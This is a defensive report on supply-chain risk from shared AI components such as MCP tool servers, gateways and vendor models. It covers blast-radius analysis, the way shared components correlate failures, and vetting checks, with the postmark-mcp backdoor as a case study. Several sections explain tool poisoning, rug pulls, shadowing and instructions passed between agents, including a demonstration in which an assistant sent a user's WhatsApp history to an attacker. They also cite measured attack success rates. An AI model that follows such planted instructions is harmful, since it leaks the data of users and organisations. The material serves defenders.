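# Supply-chain risk from shared AI components: how far a compromise spreads and how to cut the component off

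## Shared AI components and what trusting one hands over

A software supply chain consists of the libraries and hosted services that an organisation runs but did not write, and the channels that deliver and update them. AI systems have one too. A company that offers its customers a chatbot rarely trains the underlying model, and often writes only part of the software that connects the model to the company's records and email. Like many other companies, it gets the rest from outside, often from the same few suppliers. A shared component is an outside model, tool server, gateway, library or registry (a public catalogue from which developers download software) that several systems depend on. If one fails, every system that relies on it may fail on the same day.

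AI applications have good reason to share components. Without a common standard, each application needs its own connector to each tool. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) gives the example of three applications and three tools, which need nine custom integrations but only six connections if they all use one protocol. One server can then serve many applications, so one bad server can affect many applications.

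Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). By December 2025 its software kits had 97 million downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the project's July 2026 release post puts the figure for its main kits at close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These figures don't count users, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, and the two may not cover the same kits. Still, growth this large leaves little doubt that a great many systems now depend on the same components.

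### One request through a support agent

Suppose a retailer handles customer support with an agent, a system in which a model chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The retailer's developers wrote the application that receives her message. Everything else comes from outside: a gateway, a vendor's model, an MCP server for email that another firm runs remotely, and an MCP server for the customer database, which the developers downloaded as a package and run on the retailer's own machine.

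Her message reaches the application as plain text. The application adds the retailer's standing instructions for the model, such as how large a refund it may promise, and the descriptions of the tools that the two MCP servers offer. The retailer controls everything in this step except the tool descriptions, which the makers of the two servers wrote.

The bundle then goes to the gateway, a layer through which an organisation sends its model or tool calls. The application identifies itself with an internal key. The gateway replaces that key with the one the vendor issued to the retailer, may log or filter the text, and forwards the bundle. The retailer sets the gateway's rules, but if it bought or downloaded the gateway, somebody else wrote the code that reads every prompt and holds the keys. This access makes the gateway useful for enforcing policy, but also attractive to attackers.

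The model runs on the vendor's machines, under the vendor's control, and returns only text. Here the text is a structured request to call the database tool with the customer's email address. Nothing has happened in the retailer's systems yet. The application can carry out the request, refuse it, or ask a member of staff first. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes this kind of human approval as the main defence against harmful agent actions, and often the only one.

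The application approves the call and passes it to the database server, which holds the database password. The server runs the query and returns the customer's name, address and orders, which the application appends to the conversation. The application then sends the whole conversation through the gateway again, because the model retains nothing between calls. The customer's record has now reached the vendor, although nobody connected the vendor to the database.

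Finally, the model generates a request to send an email confirming the refund. The application sends the recipient, subject and body to the remote email server, along with an access token that proves its right to use the service. The server's operator then controls the message and can send it as written, keep a copy, or change it. The server's reply, presumably "sent", returns as text and becomes part of the model's input.

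Code crossed the boundary too, but before the customer wrote, when the developers installed the database package. Each update brings in more code.

### How MCP divides the work

In MCP's terms, the retailer's application is the *host*, and the *servers* offer tools, data to read and prompt templates. The host creates a *client* for each server, which is software that talks only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the official specification, makes the host responsible for permitting connections, enforcing consent and combining what the servers supply. The full conversation is supposed to stay with the host, and no server should see into another. The email server therefore receives one message to send, without the customer's order history.

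This boundary separates the servers' connections, but both servers can still influence the model, which reads their output in a single conversation and can copy a detail from the database into the next email. The maintainers' post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026), attributes the risk to the session rather than to any one server, since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

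A client learns what a server can do by requesting its tool list. Each entry has a name, a schema for the inputs and, usually, a description in ordinary language. The host passes these to the model, which picks a tool largely on the strength of the description. So a description is documentation and also an input to the model's decisions, and an attacker who can edit it can plant instructions there (tool poisoning). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains several provisions that matter to anyone deciding whether to trust a server:

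- The list may change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices should send them to clients that subscribe, but a dishonest server can simply stay silent.
- The list may differ with the caller's authorization. A reviewer with a test account may not see the tools that the live system sees.
- A tool may carry annotations about its own behaviour. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they already trust the server, which rather returns the question to where it started.
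- A person *should* be able to deny any tool call. The specification recommends this and does not require it.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists two standard transports, the channels over which client and server exchange messages. In the local transport, which Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes, the client launches the server as a subprocess on its own machine and the two exchange lines of text. Unless the host or the operating system confines the server, it has the same rights as the account that launched it, and can open files and network connections unrelated to its tools. A remote server, which the client reaches over HTTP, keeps the operator's code off the retailer's machine, but the retailer cannot see that code and the operator can change it at any time.

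Credentials follow the same split. A local server takes them from its environment, typically settings that the host passes on at launch. For remote servers the protocol relies on OAuth, a web standard by which a user lets one program act for them at another service without handing over a password. The sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to an authorization server, which may belong to a different organisation.
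2. The client opens that authorization server in the user's browser, naming the MCP server it wants to reach and the permissions (*scopes*) it needs.
3. The user approves. The client receives a short code and exchanges it for an access token.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server checks that the token was meant for it.

The last check limits the damage from a stolen token, since a token for the email server should not work anywhere else. An explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation adds that even when a token is valid, the MCP server must still apply the scopes and its own local policy. But authorization is optional in MCP, so a server may not require a token. When a client needs another permission, the specification has it request its old scopes along with the new one, so a client in long use tends to accumulate rights. These rules also cover only the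 link between client and server. If the database server logs in to the database as an administrator, anyone who controls that server has administrator access to the database, even if the client's token is narrow.

All of this describes the current version, dated 2026-07-28. That version made the protocol stateless, so each request now carries everything needed to answer it. It also removed the opening handshake and session that Gaire and colleagues and Schlapbach describe. HTTP requests must now name the method and the tool in their headers, so a gateway can block a particular tool without reading the message body. The maintainers aim to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

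In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that began with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A group of Core Maintainers decides which proposals enter a release. Its leaders are David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, and Den Delimarsky, who joined him in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the charter that Model Context Protocol publishes, changes to the governance rules need the approval of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the consent of LF Projects, LLC. The maintainers look after the protocol, but anyone can write a server that uses it, and a server's conformity with the specification is no evidence that its author is honest.

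### Libraries, tool servers and vendor models

The word "dependency" covers all the outside parts of the retailer's agent, but the retailer stands in a very different position towards each.

| | Library | Remote tool server | Vendor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Inside the customer's own program | On the operator's machines | On the vendor's machines, or a cloud provider's |
| What the customer can examine | The files themselves | The tool list and the results of calls | Inputs and outputs |
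| Who decides when it changes | The customer, if it pins the version | The operator | The vendor |
| What it can touch | Whatever the program can reach | The contents of each call, and any account whose credentials it holds | The whole conversation, and the choice of every tool call |

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version or content hash so that it does not update by itself. The retailer can pin its database server because a local MCP server arrives as files, like a library. The server affects the model as any other tool server does, so it belongs in two columns. The retailer cannot pin the vendor's model this way because it has no file to hash. Many vendors offer dated model names, and asking for one is sensible, but the customer still relies on the vendor to keep the model the same. The vendor could change the weights, the filters around them, or the software that serves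 them without changing the name, and need not announce it unless a contract requires it to.

Inspecting the model would be of limited help, even if the vendor allowed it. An engineer can read a library's source and find the line that sends data abroad, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights and establish how it will handle the next customer complaint. Far more also depends on the model than on a typical library. If the code that prints invoices breaks, the retailer loses only its invoices, whereas the model determines which tool the agent calls, with what arguments, and what the customer hears afterwards.

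### Blast radius, severance and the runbook

The *blast radius* of a component is everything an attacker can read, change or steer after taking it over. For the email server, this includes the messages that pass through it and the mail account behind it. It also includes anything that text in the server's replies can get the model to do with the database tool. The database server's blast radius covers every customer, not only the one with the broken kettle, and probably some files on the machine. With more agents, there are soon too many dependencies to trace from memory. Schlapbach, who works in IT at Swiss Federal Railways, reports more than 1,000 dependencies between tools in an ecosystem of somewhat over ten agents.

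*Severance* means ending a system's dependence on a component: its connection, credentials, code, configuration and function. Switching the component off does only part of this. If an engineer at the retailer kills the database server's process, it may well be running again soon, because MCP's specification advises clients to restart a local server that exits unexpectedly. Even if it stays down, the password in its settings still works, and the retailer still needs to look up orders to handle refunds. Somebody must also revoke the password (make it invalid), remove the server from the configuration, and find another way to look up orders.

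A *runbook* is a written, rehearsed procedure that sets out who does what, and in which order, when a defined event occurs.

### Malicious, compromised, vulnerable or withdrawn

What the retailer should do about a failed component depends on how it failed. Gaire and colleagues distinguish three threats that news coverage tends to conflate: developers who publish deceptive servers or turn a server malicious after installation; outsiders who slip tampered installers or updates into the supply chain; and servers with weak authentication or excessive privileges, which make them vulnerable to attack. A component can also simply disappear, which makes four conditions in total.

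A **malicious** component comes from someone who intended harm, so it has no good version to return to. The retailer should remove it entirely, distrust anything else the same author supplied, and treat everything it could reach since it was installed as exposed.

A **compromised** component has an honest maker who has lost control of it. The date of the intrusion matters most, because earlier versions may be sound, and the maker is an ally who can help establish that date. The retailer disconnects the component, replaces the credentials it held, and may reconnect it once the maker has recovered.

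A component is merely **vulnerable** if it has a flaw that no attacker is known to have used. The usual response is to patch it, or to restrict it until a patch exists. Cutting it off at once could do more damage than the flaw.

A **withdrawn** component is unavailable, or soon will be, because the supplier has closed, changed its terms or retired the product. The problem is how to keep working without it, even if nothing has been stolen. How hard that is depends mostly on how much notice the supplier gives. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, but a bankrupt supplier may give no notice.

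A strange email from the support agent could come from a hostile server, a hijacked one, an exploited flaw, or a model's mistake, and these can be hard to tell apart in the first hour. The retailer will often have to act before it knows the cause. It seems reasonable to start with the measures for a compromise, because the retailer can restore a connection later but can't recall leaked data.

There are three views on how to prepare. The first is that organisations should check components before trusting them, since a compromise is easiest to deal with if it never enters. The second is that checks will miss things, so the effort should go into limiting what any trusted component can reach. The third is that some component will fail badly despite both, so it matters most to be ready to disconnect it and carry on. A careful organisation will do some of each, but the views differ on where the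 next hour or dollar should go. If the retailer's developers have one free day before launch, on the first view they should read the database server's code, on the second they should restrict its password to the tables it needs, and on the third they should practise answering customers without it.

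## How one compromised component reaches the systems that trust it

How best to use that free day depends partly on what an attacker could reach from the database server, and how. Harm can spread through the code a component runs, the credentials it holds, the data that passes through it, and the text it supplies to a model. The first three are concerns with any outside software, and text becomes one when it can influence a model's actions.

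### Code, credentials and data

Every package that a local MCP server depends on runs with the server's rights on the machine. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. In one week, the MCP servers there contacted 11 management systems, including the firewall, more than 1,600 times. One server on the workstation depended on 69 packages. An attacker who added a few lines of code to any of them would have had the same access as the server.

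A flaw in client software can let a remote server run commands on the customer's machine, where its operator's code would not normally run. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes such a flaw in a client package called mcp-remote. During the OAuth login, the client asks the server where to send the user, and a malicious server could reply with a crafted address that made the client's machine run commands. The security vendor CloudSEK puts the package's downloads at nearly half a million. OX Security, another vendor, argues that the underlying weakness is in the way MCP starts local processes. OX estimates that more than 200,000 public servers are potentially exposed, as bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. That estimate comes from the company that found the weakness, and the exposed servers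 have not necessarily been compromised.

A stolen credential can do more damage than the compromised component that held it. A stolen token may work from the attacker's own machine, and it keeps working after its owner has deleted the component. It also gives the thief all the access its issuer granted, however little of it the component used. If the retailer's email server needs only to send refund notices but holds a token for the whole mail system, anyone who steals the token can use all of that system. In 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from the chat service Drift to enter its customers' accounts on other services. According to the abstract of the TROOPERS conference talk *Breaking the Control Plane*, MCP servers often run with production credentials although companies treat them as developer tooling. Help Net Security reports that in June 2026 a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit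 MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python, and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

An attacker who controls a component can sometimes do harm without running code on the customer's machine or stealing a key. If the operator of the retailer's email server copies messages or changes the amount in a refund notice, the retailer's logs will show only the usual calls. CloudSEK counts postmark-mcp, an email server with a backdoor, as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in the wild. The backdoor dates from September 2025, less than a year after the protocol's release. A gateway such as LiteLLM carries the traffic of many applications, so whoever controls it can copy more.

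### How text steers the model

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how one MCP server can misuse a tool that belongs to another (SmarterArticles, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, 2026). An assistant was connected to two servers, a genuine one for WhatsApp and one that offered a random fact of the day. The user approved the facts server while its description was harmless. The server then changed the description to include instructions about the WhatsApp tool. When the user asked the assistant to send an ordinary message, the model followed those instructions and sent the user's message history to a number the attacker controlled.

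The facts tool didn't have to run for the attack to work, because its description was enough, according to a catalogue of MCP vulnerabilities that appears under the name sammorrowdrums. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption didn't help, because the assistant worked with messages that WhatsApp had already decrypted for the user.

The underlying technique is tool poisoning, and MCP does little to prevent it because the protocol doesn't restrict what a tool description may contain. The input schema can contain further descriptions, where a reviewer is less likely to look. Shen and colleagues trace the weakness to the model, which cannot reliably distinguish information about a tool from a command. The security firm Trail of Bits calls the attack "line jumping" when it works through descriptions, because the hostile text reaches the model before any tool is called. A control that examines only tool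 calls will therefore miss the hostile text when it enters.

An attentive user could still block the attack in the WhatsApp demonstration if the host displayed the full text and recipient of each outgoing message for approval. The usefulness of this check depends on how many messages the user has already approved that day. SmarterArticles therefore goes too far in concluding that the demonstration made approval prompts irrelevant, although the user never had to approve a call to the malicious tool and had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

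The demonstration also involved changing a tool after it had been approved, which security researchers call a *rug pull*. According to the identity-security vendor SlashID, standard MCP clients approve a tool once and don't check its full definition again, so a provider can alter the description, or the behaviour behind it, while keeping the same name and version number. An attacker who takes over an honest provider's server can do the same. The retailer's developers could have read the whole description before approving the tool and still have ended up with a poisoned one later.

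Rug pulls, in which a component turns malicious after gaining trust, may be less common than components that are malicious from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security surveyed open-source components between July and October 2026 and found that 82% of the MCP servers it flagged were malicious in the first version it observed. The survey probably undercounts rug pulls, because a remote server that changes its behaviour but not its description is hard to flag.

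The part of the demonstration with the widest consequences is *shadowing*, in which one server's text changes how the model uses another server's tool. The WhatsApp server itself had no fault for a review to find. The harmful text came from another server, and the two came together only in the model's input. For the retailer, adding a trivial server, such as one that looks up public holidays, can therefore change the risk of the database server without changing the database server's code.

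Hostile text can also come from someone other than the server's author. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a developer's assistant read a malicious file in a public GitHub repository. The file redirected the assistant to a second tool, which sent out data from private repositories. The server that fetched the file had worked as intended. Gaire and colleagues point out that malicious content can persist in shared files and tool registries and affect later sessions or other agents. An engineer who removes a compromised server may therefore still have to search for what it wrote.

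### How often the attacks succeed

Researchers have begun to measure how often models follow planted instructions. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, reports that tool-poisoning attacks had high success rates against production MCP servers in the MCPTox benchmark.

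In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) report 2,579 completed runs with four models, in which agents automated email, handled documents, or monitored cryptocurrency. Each job included protected data or a forbidden action, and they attacked it in three ways. They counted an attack as successful only if it broke a security rule and the record of tool calls linked the violation to the attacker's input. They didn't rely on the agents' own accounts, because an agent may leave out or misdescribe the tools it used.

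Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of runs overall. Poisoned tool descriptions worked in 22.6%, malicious servers in 34.5%, and instructions in images such as scanned documents in 38.7%. Attacks that combined several tricks did not consistently do better than simple ones. Hao and Tan suggest this is because a longer attack has more steps at which it can fail.

These percentages measure how often attacks succeed once the attacker has placed text where the model will read it, not a company's chance of falling victim in a given year. They come from constructed tasks and attacks that the researchers chose. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, while attackers who tailor their text to one target may succeed more often. Even so, a defence that fails one time in four or five is a poor last safeguard, because an attacker can keep trying.

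Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, and code that runs on installation or import in 16%. Both figures are shares of flagged servers, so they don't show how common such servers are. They do suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss a good deal. Check Point Research, as cited by SmarterArticles, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads) between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Better detectors could explain some of that rise.

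### Drawing the blast radius as a graph

With four routes and several components, it's easy to overlook a path. A directed graph, which consists of points (*nodes*) and arrows between them (*edges*), makes the search systematic. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a node for every component, agent, credential and data store, and for any machine on which outside code runs.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B if somebody who controls A could read, change or steer B. Label it with the route: code, credential, data or text.
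3. Start at the component under suspicion and follow the arrows until they lead to nothing new. The nodes on the way are the *reachable set*.
4. Give each reachable node a value and a number of days exposed. Multiply the two and add up the results.

The blast radius of a component *c* is *B(c)* = Σ *w(v)* × *t(v)*, summed over every node *v* in *R(c)*, the set of nodes reachable from *c*. Here *w(v)* is the value of the node and *t(v)* is how long it is exposed, from when the attacker could first have used the path to it until somebody closes that path. Before an incident, the firm has to estimate both dates.

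A hypothetical accountancy practice has twelve staff and two agents. The scheduling agent books meetings through a calendar server, which the practice downloaded and runs on the front-desk computer. After each meeting, the agent sends a note to the bookkeeping agent, which bills the client in the ledger. Whoever installed the calendar server gave it a token for the entire office suite because that was the quickest way to make it work.

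| From | To | Route | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar server | Front-desk computer | Code | The server runs there |
| Front-desk computer | Office token | Credential | The token sits in the server's settings |
| Office token | Calendar, mailbox, client files | Credential | One token opens all of them |
| Calendar server | Calendar | Data | Every booking passes through the server |
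| Calendar server | Scheduling agent | Text | The agent's model reads the server's descriptions and replies |
| Scheduling agent | Bookkeeping agent | Text | The billing notes |
| Bookkeeping agent | Ledger | Credential | The agent has a login that can post entries |

The partners value the calendar at 1, the mailbox at 5, the ledger at 10 and the client files at 20. They assign no value to the computer, the token and the agents, because an attacker wants these mainly to reach something else, and counting them as well as what they lead to would inflate the total. The arrows from the calendar server lead to all four data stores, which are together worth 36.

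Suppose a hostile update arrives on day 0. The practice notices and removes the server on day 30, but forgets to revoke the token until day 40. The calendar, mailbox and client files, together worth 26, are exposed for 40 days, which makes 1,040. The ledger is exposed only through the text that the server feeds to the scheduling agent. If the server left no hostile text behind, that exposure ends on day 30 and adds 300. The blast radius is then 1,340, of which 260 comes from the ten-day delay in revoking the token.

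If the practice had given the calendar server a token for the calendar alone, the arrows to the mailbox and the client files would disappear. The blast radius would shrink by three-quarters to 340, with 40 from the calendar and 300 from the ledger. Setting up the narrower token takes perhaps ten minutes.

It does not protect the ledger, however. The path to the ledger runs through two agents and never uses the office token, and someone who lists only permissions would miss it. An attack along this path may fail, because each model must follow the attacker's text. If each text arrow works 22.6% of the time, as poisoned descriptions did in Hao and Tan's tests, a single attempt gets through both about 5% of the time. But the attacker can try at every booking, and over 50 bookings the chance of at least one success is about 93% if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since a model that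 ignores an instruction once may keep ignoring it. For planning, it seems safer to assume that a text arrow will work.

The graph also helps rank components. The vendor's model runs both agents, and by steering them it can change the calendar and the ledger, worth 11. With the broad token in place, the calendar server reaches more than three times as much. Most people would still expect the model to be the practice's most dangerous dependency, and its behaviour is the hardest to inspect.

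The estimated blast radius depends on the drawing having all the right arrows. A missing arrow makes the blast radius look smaller, and the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake. Settings and manuals show which server holds which password, but not where data goes once the agents start work. Hao and Tan found that they could detect some weaknesses from a written inventory of each tool's description, inputs and safeguards, but they needed records of actual runs to find data moving from one tool to another, or from an image into a tool call. A firm should therefore compare its drawing with its network and tool logs. Findings such as Corelight's count of connections to 11 management systems tend to add arrows.

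The sum is also crude because it doesn't distinguish between reading a ledger and rewriting it. A firm that cares about the difference can draw separate arrows for reading and writing and give each its own value.

### What sharing does to risk

The graph so far covers one firm. When many systems depend on the same component, sharing it may make failures more likely, or it may only make them larger.

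Suppose 20 systems each need a component, and any component has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. A compromised component brings down every system that uses it. The systems can use 20 separate components or share one.

| | 20 separate components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of systems that fail | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 33% | 2% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | Practically zero | 2% |
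| Variance | 0.39 | 7.84 |

If 20 systems each have a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the expected number of failures is 0.4, whether the systems use separate components or share one. With separate components that fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the chance of three or more is below 1%. With a shared component, there is a 2% chance that all 20 systems fail together and a 98% chance that none does. The variance, which measures how far results spread around their average, is *np*(1 − *p*) for separate components and *n*²*p*(1 − *p*) for a shared one, where *n* is the number of systems and *p* is the chance of compromise. With 20 systems, sharing a component therefore makes the variance 20 times as large.

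Whether this makes sharing worse depends on how losses grow as more systems fail. If a single leak of customer records would ruin the company, sharing is better, because it cuts the chance of any leak from 33% to 2%. If the company can cope with one failed system but not with 20, sharing is worse. For example, suppose one team restores one system a day. A lone failure causes one day of downtime, but if all 20 systems fail together, the first is down for one day and the last for 20, for a total of 210 days. Separate failures scattered over a year cause about 0.4 days of downtime on average. A shared component causes 2% of 210, or 4.2 days, more than ten times as much. The comparison changes if a single fix restores everything at once, as a good patch might, but not if each system needs new credentials and its own search for damage.

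The table assumes that every component is equally likely to be compromised. A popular component may have more maintainers and closer scrutiny, which would lower its risk, but it also offers attackers more victims for the same effort. In the repair example, the shared component's chance of compromise would have to be less than a tenth of a separate component's for sharing to be the better choice.

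The other assumption is that failures are either fully independent or fully dependent, but most real cases lie in between. For example, two tool servers from different makers may use the same library or run in the same cloud region. If the failures of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of failures becomes *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. A correlation of only 0.1 almost triples the variance, from 0.39 to 1.14. Companies that buy from 20 suppliers may therefore have less variety than they appear to.

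### Common flaws and instructions passed between agents

Components can have the same type of flaw even when they share no code. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported one type of flaw to five organisations: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it (Stanciuc, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, 2026).

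An MCP server is vulnerable to server-side request forgery if it fetches any web address an agent gives it without checking where the address leads. An attacker who can steer the agent can then make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. On a cloud machine, one of these systems may supply the machine's own credentials, so an attacker could steal them by using text to manipulate the agent.

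Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no common code or owner would all make the same mistake. JPMorgan's server fits his argument well. Its developers had adapted it from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so they added the flaw themselves. According to Mohiuddin, one of the server's two tools for fetching content checked the address against a list of permitted sites, while the other would fetch any address.

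Several of these details come from Mohiuddin alone. The Google case is better supported. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms that versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's toolbox failed to control redirects safely. One researcher went looking for these five cases, so they don't establish how common the flaw is. But they do cast doubt on the column for separate components, where the figures hold only if an attacker can learn nothing about one team's mistakes from another's.

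Mohiuddin also describes a pattern called *protocol pivoting*, in which a hostile instruction enters through one agent and spreads through the trust between agents. In Syed's version, an agent reads a planted instruction and calls an MCP tool against an internal service. It then delegates a task through a different protocol to a second agent, which accepts the task because it trusts the first. The second agent then deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity, and that service has no obvious way to tell that the request originated with the planted instruction.

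Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers this essentially a form of prompt injection, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP"). He has a point, since Mohiuddin's sequence begins with an injected instruction, and nothing would have followed if the first agent had ignored it. But that explains only how the instruction gets in. The second agent accepts the request only because the first agent passed it on, and might refuse the same request from an outsider. Better filtering at the first agent would not correct that. The second agent would need its own rules about what other agents may ask it to do.

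There is much less evidence for the full chain than for the individual flaws. The iXBT article, Stanciuc's account and Syed's document do not show an attacker using one company's agent to reach another company's. In Stanciuc's account, each organisation repaired a flaw in its own server. The iXBT article describes the work as demonstrations on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan and others, which some readers may take to mean that an instruction travelled from one organisation to the next. Syed claims detection results only on purpose-built test systems and leaves movement between protocols for further analysis.

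Within a single firm, a compromise can spread through the ordinary messages agents send each other, without a new protocol or an unusual flaw. At the accountancy practice, it could spread through the billing notes that the scheduling agent sends to the bookkeeping agent. The bookkeeping agent should treat each note as untrusted. It may use the client's name and the length of the meeting, but it should not follow instructions in the note about where to send money.

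## The case for checking components before they are trusted

Checking an MCP server before installing it can save a company from having to replace passwords, notify customers and work out what a hostile server took, which may occupy a team for weeks if the server copied a mailbox. Software teams also have years of experience with poisoned open-source packages. Vanderlee and Carrera, writing for Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, describe a series of large campaigns that used such packages in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Most of the defences against these campaigns also work for MCP servers.

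The case for checking a component before trusting it is stronger when many systems share it. If 20 systems depend on one tool server, a single review protects all 20, so a firm can justify a thorough one.

### What each check proves

An approved list names the components that staff and agents may use, and software blocks the rest. The list is only as reliable as the examination each component gets before somebody approves it. Straiker, a security vendor, advises listing specific tools rather than letting agents discover them in registries. That way, if a server later adds a tool, the model can't use it until a person approves it.

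Registries can verify publishers. The official MCP Registry ties each listing to an account, such as a GitHub user name. If the publisher lists a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run), the Registry also checks the image for a label that matches the listing, which only someone who controls the image could have added. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*, versions before 1.7.9 accepted the listing without this check whenever the site storing the image returned a "too many requests" error. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* adds that the label is the Registry's only proof of ownership for images, and that for every other package type a failed lookup stopped the listing.

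Verification establishes who controls a name, but an honest publisher can still lose control of its package. In November 2025 a token-stealing worm spread through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, records that the worm compromised the MCP server of Postman, a maker of developer tools. Checking the publisher's name would not have revealed the compromise.

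A customer can pin a component by version number or by hash. A version number is a label the publisher assigns, so a customer who pins by version relies on the registry to keep returning the same file. A hash is a short string computed from the file itself, and it changes if a single byte changes, so pinning by hash lets the customer detect any substitute. Either kind of pin is meant to keep the customer on the file they chose earlier, which helps only if that file was sound.

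Many developers accept a range of versions rather than one exact version, so that small fixes install automatically. This practice did harm in September 2025, when attackers took over one maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of 18 packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that the attackers used patch releases, the smallest kind of update, so even a narrow range let them in. MCP's official TypeScript SDK depended on the packages, which potentially exposed any server built with it.

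Customers who do update get some protection from a waiting period, during which their installer ignores a new release until it reaches a set age. pnpm (2025), which makes such an installer, notes that the malicious versions of September 2025 were gone within about 2.5 hours, and those of the November worm within about 12. Somebody has to examine new releases in the meantime, but security companies' scanners can do that even if every customer waits.

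A publisher signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder released exactly this file. Build provenance is a record of the source code and build steps, signed by the service that built the package. It exposes a publisher who shows clean code in public but uploads something else. Provenance cannot show that the source code was harmless or that the build account was under its rightful owner's control. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* describes a series of attacks in which one carried valid provenance and a later one carried forged provenance.

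A software bill of materials is an inventory of every package in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models, datasets and tool servers, with their versions and suppliers, though for a vendor's model the customer can record only what the vendor states. An inventory does not block any component, but it is useful when someone announces that a component is hostile and the company needs to know within the hour whether and where it runs that component.

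One check applies specifically to tools whose descriptions a model reads. When the company approves a server, it saves a copy of every tool's name, description and input schema. The host or gateway compares the live tool list with that copy at each connection. If anything differs, it blocks the server until a person has reviewed the change. This would have stopped the random-fact server in the WhatsApp demonstration. *MCP04:2025*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, lists unauthorised schema changes as a warning sign. Since a server may show different tools to different callers, the company should make its copy using the same account as the live system. The check can't detect a change in what a tool does if its name, description and schema stay the same.

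### The postmark-mcp backdoor

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies, including receipts and password resets. In September 2025 it had an MCP server on GitHub, but Postmark later said it had never published the server on npm. On 15 September a developer known as phanpak, who maintained 31 other npm packages, uploaded a copy to npm under the name postmark-mcp (The Hacker News, 2025). Koi, the security company that exposed the package, describes him as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

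The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that put a hidden recipient on every email the server sent. The emails still arrived and the agent received the usual confirmation, but a copy of each went to an address at the developer's domain. Koi published its findings on 25 September. The developer did not answer Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already on customers' machines kept forwarding mail.

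Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but this one took two days. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan report from another security company, dates even version 1.0.9 to about 15 September. The episode looks more like an impersonation that was briefly harmless than a long-trusted tool that turned malicious, and this affects which checks would have worked.

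The extent of the damage is uncertain. Koi assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and counted each of those 300 as a separate organisation. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, they would lose 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. But The Hacker News puts the package's total downloads at 1,643, and even that is more than the number of customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the figure of 300 but derives it from 15,000 users, and 20% of 15,000 is 3,000.

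| Check | What it would have shown | When it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the package in Postmark's own documentation | Postmark did not publish it | 15 September, before any installation |
| Looking at the package's background | New, no declared source repository, no other packages depending on it | 15 September, as a warning only |
| Reading the code at installation | Nothing in the first 15 versions | Not before 17 September |
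| Pinning one of the first 15 versions | The backdoor never arrives | 17 September |
| Comparing each update with the previous version | One new line with an extra recipient | 17 September |
| Comparing tool descriptions | Probably nothing, because Koi found no other change | Never |
| Waiting seven days before installing a release | Nothing, but the backdoor arrives only on 24 September | Shortens the exposure |
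| Waiting two weeks | Koi's report comes first | 25 September |
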